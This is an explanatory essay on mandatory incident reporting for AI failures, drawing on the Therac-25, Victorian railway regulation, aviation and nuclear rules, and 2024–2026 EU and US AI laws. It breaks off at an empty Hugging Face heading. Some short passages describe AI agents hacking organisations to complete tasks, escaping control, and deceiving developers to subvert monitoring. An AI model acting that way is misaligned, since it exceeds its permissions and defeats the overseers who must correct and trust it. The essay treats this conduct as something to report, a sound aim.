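# Mandatory incident reporting for AI system failures and its historical precedents

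## What incident reporting is for and how it works

Mandatory incident reporting legally requires those who make or run a hazardous system to tell an authority when it fails. Governments imposed it on railways in the nineteenth century and later on aviation, nuclear power and medical devices. In the 2020s some extended it to artificial intelligence (AI). The reports help an authority to find faults that no single operator would recognise, and to hold operators responsible for harm that might otherwise stay private.

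The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, shows how little one operator can see. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the computer-controlled machine to treat cancer with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what each clinic knew when its patients began to suffer burns. According to Leveson's later account, *Medical Devices*, only eleven of the machines were in use, and they massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987.

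In December 1985, a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip after treatment with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. The hospital staff considered her chemotherapy and the machine's slotted trays as causes. They also X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. When they wrote to the manufacturer, AECL, a support supervisor replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused the burn and that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The hospital settled on "cause unknown". In fact, patients in Georgia and Ontario had received overdoses from Therac-25 machines months earlier.

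In March 1986 a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed an underdose. Later simulations indicated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled them saying that they knew of no overexposures. The clinic had treated more than 500 patients on the machine over two years without a serious accident, so it was reasonable to guess that the cause was a rare electrical fault. The clinic put the machine back into service on April 7, and four days later it overdosed a second patient. Both patients died. Hager and the operator worked out only after the second overdose that the fault occurred whenever someone corrected a prescription very quickly.

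Comparing the accidents suggested a different explanation from examining one alone. AECL had blamed the Ontario overdose on a faulty switch, but Leveson and Turner point out that the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries closely resembled those in a later accident in Yakima, which investigators traced to software. In March 1987 the manufacturer, the clinics and the regulators finally met to review all six accidents together. A Canadian regulator said they reached a consensus in a day.

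### The reporting cycle

Each of those overdoses was an incident, meaning an event in which a system's failure or unwanted action causes harm or breaks a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The University of Chicago had several near misses without knowing it. Its Therac-20, an older model, blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it, but separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. After hearing about the overdoses in Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' erratic editing was triggering the same software error. The error was a systematic fault, which is a cause built into a design, rule or practice that will produce the same failure again.

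Sources define "incident" differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, and the AI laws each have their own definitions. Near misses make up most of the evidence in some fields. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

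Reporting regimes follow the same basic cycle. Someone detects a failure and checks it against the trigger, the legal definition or threshold that determines whether an event must be reported. If the event qualifies, a report goes to the authority, which compares it with other reports. Investigators look for the cause, the developer or operator corrects it, and the authority shares the lesson with everyone who runs a similar system.

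Almost every step of reporting went wrong with the Therac-25. The dose sensors saturated under the concentrated beam and registered a low dose, so the patients' injuries were the only real sign of how serious the problem was. US law required manufacturers and importers to report, but hospitals had no such duty until Congress amended the law in 1990. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, apparently did not hear of the first overdose until after the Tyler accidents. Under-reporting is a problem in every field, and a government study from that period estimated that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

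A mistaken correction can also do damage. After the Ontario overdose, AECL modified the suspect switch mechanism and told hospitals that its analysis showed the machine was now safer by at least five orders of magnitude. The Yakima physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out the machine as the cause because of this claim.

Comparing failure counts also requires a measure of exposure, the amount of use (treatments, flights, automated decisions) by which a count is divided to give a rate. Ten failures in a thousand uses and ten in a billion require different responses. If reports double, an authority without exposure figures cannot tell whether the system has become more dangerous or is just being used more. The increase could also mean that people have become more willing to report failures.

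### Who reports, and how reporting differs from other controls

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes three types of incident reporting. Mandatory reporting requires organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Voluntary reporting permits and encourages individuals and groups to report incidents, often under clear guidelines. Public reporting, which CSET calls citizen reporting, collects accounts from ordinary people, journalists and watchdog groups.

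CSET argues for combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, because each has gaps. Mandates generally cover severe harm but not near misses. Voluntary reporting in healthcare left out incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Members of the public can report events that no company would disclose voluntarily, but they rarely have the technical records needed to explain them. Voluntary initiatives still handle most AI incident reporting, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

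Reporting also differs from licensing and auditing, two other ways of controlling a dangerous technology. Under licensing, an authority decides before release whether anyone may use a system. An audit examines a system or a company against a set of criteria. Both depend heavily on what the examiner thought to look for. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many AI risks become apparent only once people use a system in a particular setting. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm.

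Liability, the third control, responds to actual harm by making whoever caused an injury pay for it. But cases are handled one at a time and often in private. The first Therac-25 victim sued in November 1985, before the Yakima and Tyler overdoses. AECL did not open an investigation at that point, the parties eventually settled out of court, and the other clinics learned nothing from the suit. A reporting duty might have warned the clinic in Tyler, though it would not have compensated the first victim.

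### The case for compulsion, and the case against

The argument for mandatory rather than voluntary reporting starts from the premise that companies know more than regulators do. Companies develop, test and run their products, as Gailmard and colleagues observe, while regulators often lack the staff to look for themselves. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, a year in which the AI developer Anthropic could draw on a $4 billion investment from Amazon. But knowledge of a failure may be split among several parties. Yakima's staff knew about their own patient but not the others, while AECL knew of several cases but had examined few of them properly. A reporting duty on only one party will miss what the others know.

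An operator bears only part of the harm when its system fails. Patients suffered the burns, and AECL paid only where someone connected an injury to the machine and sued. A report also mostly benefits others, in this case patients at other hospitals. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore report less than would be best for society.

Finally, a company that admits to a fault may lose customers to a rival that has the same fault but hasn't disclosed it. Requiring every company to report removes much of that disadvantage, because rivals can no longer lawfully stay silent. Voluntary schemes have to persuade companies to report despite the disadvantage, and that can fail. Wei and Heim report that when US railways got a confidential reporting programme modelled on a successful one in aviation, only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

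There is some evidence that mandatory reporting changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where laws required companies to tell a state's attorney general about data breaches. This benefit seems to come more from deterrence than from learning, since companies may have taken better care of their data.

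However, a duty to report may add cost and produce unreliable information. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. People under threat of punishment also write defensively. When the US road safety regulator asked car manufacturers for documents about possible defects under unclear requirements, some replied in misleading and confusing language and denied that the defects existed. One later recalled its cars for the same issues the regulator had identified. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which leaves them less to report.

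Polinsky and Shavell (2012) model this last worry in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. They agree that, for any given amount of knowledge about a product, mandatory disclosure is better than voluntary disclosure, but the rule also affects how much companies learn. A company that may stay silent can study its product, advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. If it must disclose either result, it has less to gain from studying the product, so it studies less. Consumers can end up worse off under the mandate. This result holds where companies are not liable for harm or are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, they find the two rules equivalent.

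The model applies only partly to incident reporting, because it concerns what companies tell consumers about product risks, whereas an incident report tells an authority about something that has already happened. A patient is burned whether or not the manufacturer has done any research, but finding out why takes logs and tests, which a company can decline to pay for. The objection is therefore a better reason to pair a reporting duty with duties to keep records and investigate than to have no reporting duty. Gailmard and colleagues take a similar middle course: they would begin by requiring reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary channels, because broad or vague duties encourage superficial compliance and give the authority more poor data than it can handle.

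### Why AI systems can be opaque

An AI model is a trained mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. An AI system is the whole product, which combines one or more models with ordinary software, instructions and safeguards. An agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as sending emails or changing files.

An AI system is opaque when the people who must judge it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. This can happen for three reasons, which need different remedies.

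Secrecy is the simplest obstacle. AECL refused to give the clinics its source code, and AI developers likewise invoke trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry. A legislature can overcome secrecy by ordering disclosure, at least to an authority.

Even after a failure is disclosed, its cause can be hard to find because the system is complex. The Tyler fault appeared only when an operator typed fast enough, and thousands of hours of use had not exposed it. An AI product may combine one company's model with another's modifications and a third's data. Gailmard and colleagues note that those who adapt a model can unintentionally introduce new risks. Experts with good records can often find the cause of such a failure, but it takes time.

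The remaining reason is specific to machine learning. People wrote the Therac-25's program, so Leveson and Turner could identify the routine that stopped checking for changes too early. A modern AI model's behaviour comes largely from parameters, often billions of numbers, that an automatic training process adjusted to improve its outputs. An investigator who had all of them still might not learn why the model refused a loan or deleted a file, because researchers can interpret only parts of some models and cannot yet reliably determine the cause of a given decision.

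Incident reporting is attractive for AI systems because it doesn't require access to their internals. Hager found the Tyler fault by repeating the operator's keystrokes, without AECL's code. Reproducing a failure is harder with AI, since the same request can produce different outputs on different occasions. An investigator may learn very little from one failure, which makes comparing many more valuable.

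### Seven ways in which regimes differ

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries and derived seven dimensions on which any regime can be placed.

| Dimension | What it decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | What the regime is for | Learning from failures; accountability for harm |
| Actors | Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments |
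| Type of incident | What kind of harm is at issue | Safety; rights; security |
| Level of risk | How close the event came to harm | Hazard (a dangerous property); situation (a hazard exposed to the world); near miss; harm |
| Enforcement | Whether reporting is a legal duty | Voluntary; mandatory |
| Anonymity | Who knows the reporter's identity | Everyone who sees the report; a few trusted people; nobody else |
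| Action afterwards | What the recipient does | Share with trusted parties; publish; investigate; penalise |

A reporting regime's goal tends to determine its other design choices. A regime meant for learning usually protects reporters so that they will be candid. Accountability requires names and penalties, which make people less candid. Wei and Heim find few regimes that achieve both goals and suggest that governments may need separate ones. Proposals for AI have often left these choices unaddressed. Of 30 articles that Wei and Heim examined, 21 did not discuss anonymity, 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be mandatory, and only three covered all seven dimensions.

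The list omits deadlines, although a report can't help prevent further harm until it arrives. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes them in its narrower definition of a reporting duty, which consists of a body to report to, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 105 entries on serious incident reporting in its survey, only 27 record a provision that imposes or recommends some form of reporting duty. The other 78 record that none exists.

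## How railway accident reporting began and what it exposed

Under Britain's Railway Regulation Act 1842, every railway company had 48 hours to tell the Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways, about any accident that seriously injured a member of the public. A company that wilfully failed to report one owed £5 for each day of delay.

Two years earlier, the Railway Regulation Act 1840 had let the Board order companies to send in returns listing every accident that caused personal injury and stating how many passengers and how much freight they carried. The Board could therefore, in principle, compare accidents with the amount of traffic, but the traffic figures could arrive late. When Captain Douglas Galton reviewed the accidents of 1856 in the Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* (1857), he could not calculate a death rate because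 the companies had not yet sent their traffic figures for the second half of the year.

Officials soon began to look for patterns in the returns. In their report of February 1842, which The Peel Web reproduces in *Railway accidents*, they counted 17 cases in eight months of a train running into another travelling ahead of it, but only five in the next nine months. They credited much of the fall to precautions they had recommended, such as fixed signals at stations and better tail lamps. A fall that large is unlikely to be chance, but the officials were judging their own work, and the companies were also gaining experience.

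### Reporting accidents that hurt nobody

The 1842 Act also let the Board demand returns of serious accidents "whether attended with personal Injury or not". The Board could therefore ask about near misses, though companies did not have to volunteer them. Parliament made these returns privileged, so no court could accept them as evidence.

The Regulation of Railways Act 1871 made some of this reporting automatic. Under section 6, a company had to notify the Board of:

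- any accident that killed or injured anyone, including staff
- any collision involving a passenger train
- any derailment of all or part of a passenger train
- any other kind of accident that the Board named by order, if it was likely to kill or injure someone.

Companies had to report a collision or derailment even if no passenger was hurt, which makes section 6 an early near-miss rule. It also left them less room for interpretation, because whether a train had left the rails was harder to dispute than whether an injury was "serious". The Board could add new kinds of accident by order, without going back to Parliament. Section 6 of the 1871 Act still had the same four categories in April 1994.

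However, the 1871 Act ended this protection from the courts. It repealed the reporting sections of the 1842 Act, as the Irish Statute Book notes, and created no similar privilege.

### Inspectors who could not give orders

The 1840 Act created railway inspectors and barred anyone who had been a railway director within the past year from becoming one. Inspectors could enter a railway and examine its tracks, buildings and engines, but they had no right to question anyone. Galton complained that they could visit the scene of an accident but made any further inquiries "on sufferance", and that the Board could publish their reports only by presenting them to Parliament.

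The 1871 Act fixed both problems. Inspectors could now summon a company's managers and staff, require answers and demand any books or papers they considered important. In serious cases the Board could order a formal investigation in open court, with witnesses under oath. The investigators had to report the causes of the accident, and the Board had to publish their report.

But the same Act denied inspectors "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company". An inspector could find out why a train had crashed and make the cause public, but could not make the company install a signal.

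The Board had more control over new lines because it could postpone their opening until they met its safety requirements. As Byles describes in the textbook *First Principles of Railway Signalling*, new lines therefore opened with modern safeguards while some older and busier lines ran without them. The Board could not order a company to add a safeguard to an old line, even if the lack of one had just caused an accident.

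Galton thought Parliament was right to hold back because railways were too complicated, and changing too quickly, for a law to prescribe how to run them. A fixed standard, he argued, might stop companies from improving on it, and managers who followed it could disclaim responsibility when something went wrong. He wanted a public inquiry into every important accident instead, because managers were unlikely to expose their own mistakes, and coroners investigated only deaths and knew little about railways. Shareholders ultimately paid for accidents, so they had good reason to demand changes once they knew the cause.

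### What the accidents had in common

Galton tested whether train crashes could be blamed on whoever had missed a signal or set the track wrongly. He added up the causes that inspectors had assigned to accidents over four years.

| Year | Accidents investigated | Pure chance was the only cause | Staff negligence was one of the causes | Staff negligence was the only or main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
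| 1853 | 76 | 5 | 28 | Not stated |
| 1854 | 85 | 16 | 36 | 3 |
| 1855 | 94 | 10 | 36 | 16 |
| 1856 | 71 | 3 | 27 | 6 |

The Board chose which accidents to investigate, so these figures may not represent all accidents, but they suggest that most were not caused by bad luck or careless workers. Galton concluded that most came from things managers controlled but had failed to fix "through negligence or false economy". Even what looked like carelessness was often a habit managers had tolerated for years. After a collision at Welwyn, a fireman said that his crew regularly passed the caution signal at 35 or 40 miles an hour. The inspector, Lieutenant-Colonel Wynne, had found that drivers everywhere disregarded caution signals.

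Sixteen of the collisions in 1856 involved trains following each other on the same line. Most companies kept such trains apart by time, typically by holding the second at the station for five minutes. This failed whenever the first train broke down or the second was faster. On the Chester and Holyhead Railway, a goods train set off on a 14-mile run at 20 miles an hour, which would take 42 minutes. The company sent a mail train after it 17 minutes later at 40 miles an hour, so the mail train was due at the end of the run four minutes before the goods train. The mail train hit the goods train after about 11 miles. The timetable had a systematic fault that the goods crew could not have removed by taking more care.

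Inspectors spent decades urging companies to adopt three remedies. One was block working, which keeps trains apart by distance instead of time. The company divides the line into sections, and signalmen use the telegraph to keep each train out of a section until the previous one has left it. Galton reported that collisions were much less frequent under this system, although three accidents happened in 1856 on lines that used it, one of them because a telegraph clerk forgot about a train.

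Interlocking guards against mistakes at points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. It links the points to the signals mechanically, so a signalman can't signal a train to proceed along one route when the points are set for another. Ten of the accidents in 1856 happened at points.

Continuous brakes act on carriages throughout the train from a single control. Trains of the 1850s had brakes on only a few vehicles. Galton judged that a large majority of the collisions would not have happened if drivers could have stopped within three or four hundred yards. The Board had already written to companies about brake power in 1844.

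### Armagh and the move to compulsion

Many companies adopted these safeguards. To keep track of the rest, Parliament passed two more reporting laws. From 1873 companies had to state how much of their network had block working and interlocking, and from 1878 they also had to report how far they had adopted continuous brakes. Byles suggests that the 1873 law may also have been meant to pressure the slower companies.

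The Board wrote to companies again in 1877, urging them to settle on a suitable brake without delay, but many still had not done so twelve years later. In June 1889 the MP Francis Channing told the minister responsible, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, that inspectors had repeatedly recommended automatic brakes since 1877 in their reports on "many hundred accidents". Yet 18% of the rolling stock on English lines had no continuous brake, he said, and another 22% had brakes that did not meet the Board's conditions. Hicks Beach agreed that this was broadly correct, according to Hansard, the official report of parliamentary debates.

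Channing was asking because of a disaster six days earlier. On June 12, 1889, a train of 15 vehicles carrying a Sunday school excursion left Armagh, in the north of Ireland, and stalled about 200 yards short of the top of a long hill. Major-General C. S. Hutchinson (1889) found in the Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster* that James Elliott, a clerk in charge of the train, decided to divide it and take the front part ahead first. But the train had a simple vacuum brake, which works only while the carriages are connected to the engine. When a porter uncoupled the train, only a hand brake and some stones under the wheels held the rear ten vehicles. The front part nudged them as it tried to start, and they ran back down the hill for a mile and a half. There was no block working on the line, so another passenger train had already left Armagh, and the runaway vehicles hit it. At least 78 people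 died and 260 were injured.

Hutchinson repeated the climb with the same engine and a train of about the same weight. An experienced driver reached the top without difficulty, and the hand brake at the rear held ten vehicles even when the front part of the train bumped them. Hutchinson concluded that someone had failed to apply the brake fully or that a passenger had interfered with it, and he held Elliott most responsible. He wrote that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision despite these mistakes. Unlike a simple brake, an automatic brake is held off by the connection to the engine, so it comes on by itself if the train separates. Block working would have kept the second train at the station and made the collision much less severe.

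Hutchinson had given the same company, the Great Northern Railway of Ireland, similar advice in 1878. After investigating a collision between two parts of a divided train, he told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented it. The company was free to ignore this advice, and replied that it was only trying out the simple brake. Hicks Beach confirmed this history in the Hansard exchange *Great Northern of Ireland Railway Company*, and agreed that the same brake was in use at Armagh. Four days later he told the Commons that the company had block working on only 23 of its 518 miles of line.

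Parliament ended that freedom 11 weeks after the disaster. The Regulation of Railways Act 1889 allowed the Board to order any company to adopt block working, interlocking and continuous brakes on its passenger services. The Act listed what the brakes had to do, such as apply themselves if the connection failed, but did not name a brand. It also let companies borrow to cover the cost, which mattered for small and poor lines.

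Past accident reports helped make the case for the new law. In the Commons debate on the bill, Hicks Beach went through the accidents of 1888 by type and pointed out those that block working or better brakes might have prevented. He said the Board needed the power to deal with "recalcitrant" companies. One MP, John Brunner, objected much as Galton had. He welcomed public pressure on railway managers but did not want officials choosing their equipment.

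The law left out another danger that inspectors had known about for decades. Galton had warned in 1857 that many workers were being crushed while coupling wagons, and described safer couplings already in use on American railways. Hicks Beach's first bill of 1889 covered couplings, but he withdrew it after what he called "very large and persistent opposition". One supporter of the clause blamed the owners of private wagons.

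Near misses could also still go unreported. According to Channing, less than four weeks after Armagh, 34 vehicles broke away from another Great Northern train, ran downhill for several miles and missed a mail train only because the mail train was 40 minutes late. Hicks Beach replied that the facts were "not quite as stated" and that he hardly thought it a case for inquiry. A runaway that caused no collision, derailment or injury had to be reported only if the Board had specifically named that kind of accident.

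### Broken axles and the limits of collecting failures

Once inspectors had compared enough collisions, it was fairly easy to see why one train caught up with another. Broken axles were more mysterious. On May 8, 1842, an axle snapped on the leading engine of a crowded train from Versailles to Paris. The carriages behind piled up and caught fire. More than 50 people died, many of them trapped because the railway had locked the carriage doors. (Staff had locked the doors at Armagh too, 47 years later.)

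Axles sometimes broke after years of good service, under loads they should have carried easily. William Rankine, a young Scottish engineer, examined broken axles and presented his explanation to the Institution of Civil Engineers in 1843. He found that a fine crack had formed around the axle at the sharp corner where its narrow end met the thicker body. The crack had slowly grown inwards until the remaining iron was too thin to bear the load. The iron was still fibrous, which contradicted a popular theory that vibration gradually turned tough, fibrous iron into brittle crystals. Rankine recommended replacing the sharp corner with a gradual curve.

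Rankine could work out where the cracks started and how they spread because he had the broken parts from several failures to compare. Such parts are more informative than a written notice that an axle has failed. But he could not determine from them how much load an axle could safely carry, or for how long, because nobody knew what forces had acted on each axle, and a collection of broken axles leaves out those that survived.

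Answering those questions took experiments. From the late 1850s August Wöhler, an engineer on a Prussian railway, measured the forces on axles in ordinary service. He then built machines that rotated pieces of metal under a load, bending them back and forth with every turn, and counted the turns until they broke. By 1870 he had shown that a load far too small to break an axle at once could break it if repeated often enough, a process engineers now call fatigue. Heavier loads broke the metal sooner, while below a certain load it could survive millions of turns. Engineers had learned what to test from collected failures, but they needed controlled tests to find a limit to design to. Investigators of AI failures may need a similar combination.

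### The American version

Massachusetts relied on publicity even more than Britain did. In 1869 the state set up a board of railroad commissioners that could investigate accidents and make recommendations but had little power to enforce them. In *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879), Charles Francis Adams Jr. wrote that one of his main aims as a commissioner had been to use accident reports to spread the use of safety devices, including the Westinghouse air brake, interlocking and electric signals. He had a strong local example in the August 1871 accident at Revere, near Boston, where an express ran into the back of a stopped train and killed 29 people.

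A state board could not collect accident reports from the whole country. In 1901 Congress passed the Accident Reports Act, which required interstate railroads to send monthly reports to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. The reports had to list collisions, derailments, and injuries to passengers and staff on duty, and give their causes. A second Act replaced it in 1910 and gave the commission power to investigate serious accidents itself.

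In the 1901 Act, Congress also barred anyone from using a railroad's report against it in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. The 1910 Act extended this rule to the commission's own investigation reports. Injured passengers could still sue, but they had to prove their case with other evidence, such as witness testimony. Many modern protections are broader and can also shield the person who reports from punishment.

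Britain had done the opposite in 1871, when it dropped its privilege. Galton had argued that publicity would do companies little extra harm in court, and that juries might even favour a company if an inquiry showed that it could not have prevented the accident. The American rule is based on the idea that companies will be more candid if their reports can't be used against them in court. Comparing the two countries' safety records cannot settle which view was right, because too much else differed. *Railway Statistics* (Farnworth, 2024) reproduces figures that put American passengers' risk of death or injury around 1900 at nearly eight times that of British passengers. But the Americans also made longer journeys, and the two countries may have counted accidents differently.

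### How much did reporting achieve?

British train travel became much safer. Farnworth's figures, from a 1903 magazine article, cover only accidents beyond the passengers' control. They show one passenger death for every 17.9 million journeys in 1877–81 and one for every 75.6 million in 1897–1901. Injuries fell from 4,330 to 2,988, though the number of journeys almost doubled.

That comparison probably overstates the effect of better signals and brakes, because deaths were rare enough that a single accident could change the trend. The earlier period includes the Tay Bridge disaster of 1879, when a bridge in Scotland collapsed under a train and killed around 75 people. Without those deaths, the risk fell by a little more than half rather than about three quarters. The Armagh disaster falls between the two periods, so it affects neither figure.

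The timing also makes it hard to give the 1889 Act all the credit. Deaths in train accidents fell from 51 in 1880 to 25 in 1887, and injuries from 1,023 to 647, according to figures cited in Turnip Rail's *Whilst Passing over or Standing on Buffers During Shunting* (2011). Turnip Rail attributes the improvement to the gradual spread of block working and continuous brakes, which the Act had not yet made compulsory.

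Accounts of the period disagree about why companies adopted them. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) says in *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015) that Britain's good record is mostly due to the railway inspectorate's work, and quotes a veteran inspector who credits "nagging the industry". ORR is not a neutral source, since it is the regulator that now includes the inspectorate. Byles gives more credit to the companies, most of which installed safety equipment voluntarily, but also thinks the Board's moral authority had an influence. The Irish Times, in *A runaway disaster*, treats the 1889 Act as the turning point, after the railways had long argued successfully for self-regulation.

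These explanations conflict less than they seem to. A company that installed block working voluntarily may have been persuaded by inspectors' reports that it worked, or may have feared being named in the next one. It may also have wanted to run more trains or avoid paying compensation. The accident figures can't separate these motives. The Great Northern of Ireland gives clearer evidence of the limits of persuasion, since it received a specific warning from an inspector and did not act on it for 11 years. Most plausibly, published reports helped to spread good practice among companies that were willing to change, and a law was needed to make the others change.

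Railway workers benefited much less. Turnip Rail found no comparable improvement in other kinds of accident, such as those that killed people shunting wagons or working on the line. Ninety-nine people died while working on the track in 1887, and another 93 died while walking, crossing or standing on the line on duty. Passenger train accidents dominated the inquiries and the debates in Parliament, but they caused only a small share of railway deaths. *The Railway Death-Rate*, in the Wellingborough & Kettering News, reported that just 18 of the 1,076 people who died on the railways in 1890 were passengers in accidents they were not responsible for.

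## Which events must be reported

Under Britain's 1871 Act, a railway company had to report a derailed passenger train even if nobody was hurt. Many later laws also require a report after a specified event that anyone present can recognise. Others require one only when a system has caused harm, or when the operator judges that serious harm has become more likely. AI laws mostly take this second approach, and when AI agents broke into several organisations' systems in 2026, it was unclear whether those laws required a report.

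### Triggers in aviation and nuclear power

Under 49 CFR Part 830, the operator of a civil aircraft must notify the National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal accident investigator, of every accident. An accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between the time anyone boards for a flight and the time everyone has left. Serious injuries include most broken bones, but not simple fractures of fingers, toes or the nose. These definitions leave operators little room to argue, but they cover only events that have already harmed people or damaged the aircraft.

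The same rule lists events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, that operators must report even if no damage results, so an operator doesn't have to estimate how close the aircraft came to crashing. However, a list can include only events that somebody has thought of.

Annex 13, the international standard on aircraft accident investigation, relies more on judgement. It defines a "serious incident" as one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. This definition can cover a near miss that nobody thought to list, but two people may disagree about how probable the accident was. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the standard, therefore gives examples, such as a near collision that required an avoiding manoeuvre.

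Under 10 CFR 50.73, American nuclear plants must report releases of radioactive material above set limits, unplanned activations of the system that shuts down the reactor, and any event or condition that could have prevented certain safety systems from working. They must do so whether or not the plant was running, and however minor the part that failed first. They need not report activating the shutdown system as a planned step in a test, but they must still report any other reportable event that occurs during the test.

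### The European Union's definition

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses the term "serious incident", but not for near misses. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious only if it directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption to the management or operation of critical infrastructure
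- a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four outcomes are things that have already happened, but one of them, a breach of fundamental rights, need not injure anyone. That outcome matters most for automated decisions about people. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. Companies have complained that this makes it hard to build reporting procedures.

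Two duties depend on this definition. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that Article 73 covers only developers of high-risk systems. They report to national authorities. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in machinery. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments passed that year, postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start in December 2027 for most uses and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts Article 73 as binding and in force, but the article seems to cover almost no developers until the postponed rules apply.

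Article 55(1)(c) is the more important duty for the most powerful models. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The definition fits these models awkwardly. The Therac-25's overdoses were easy to call a malfunction, but an agent that hacks a company to complete its task may not be malfunctioning. The Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines that count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

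The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, takes the same approach. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the reporting categories, such as cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model). The Code also defines near misses, but a developer has to act on one only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event seriously undermines its case for the model's safety. Even then, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*, the AI Office will probably first learn of it from an update to the developer's safety documents, not from an incident report.

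### The American definitions

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models, meaning the most powerful ones, to report "critical safety incidents". California's law sets the line at models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. All three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. The four categories are:

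1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

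AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

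Three of the four categories require actual harm, while the fourth requires a judgement about risk. California lawmakers deliberately chose a high bar. They narrowed a provision on reporting hacks to cover only those that cause physical harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press. New York's bill at the time required reports even of potential serious harm, but the state's final law uses essentially California's definition.

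The federal government has a much broader definition, but no law to enforce it. In October 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) jointly issued voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers are training and evaluating advanced agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes two terms from the guidance:

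- A **control incident** occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody instructed and so compromises the policies, controls or security measures by which its operator limits the task or preserves human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the developer is affected.
- A **control near miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

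The guidance covers only events in which the agent itself is the source of the problem. It excludes actions that are mainly the work of an adversary, such as someone who hides malicious instructions in a web page that the agent reads. A reportable event can also be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. But Fischer and Presta, writing at the end of November, found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report an agent's escape.

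| Rule | Who reports | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Binding since August 2025; the AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Applies, but most of its effect waits for the postponed high-risk rules |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | In force since January 2026 |
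| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Take effect at the start of 2027 |
| Federal guidance on control incidents | Developers that choose to | Voluntary |

### What happened at Hugging Face

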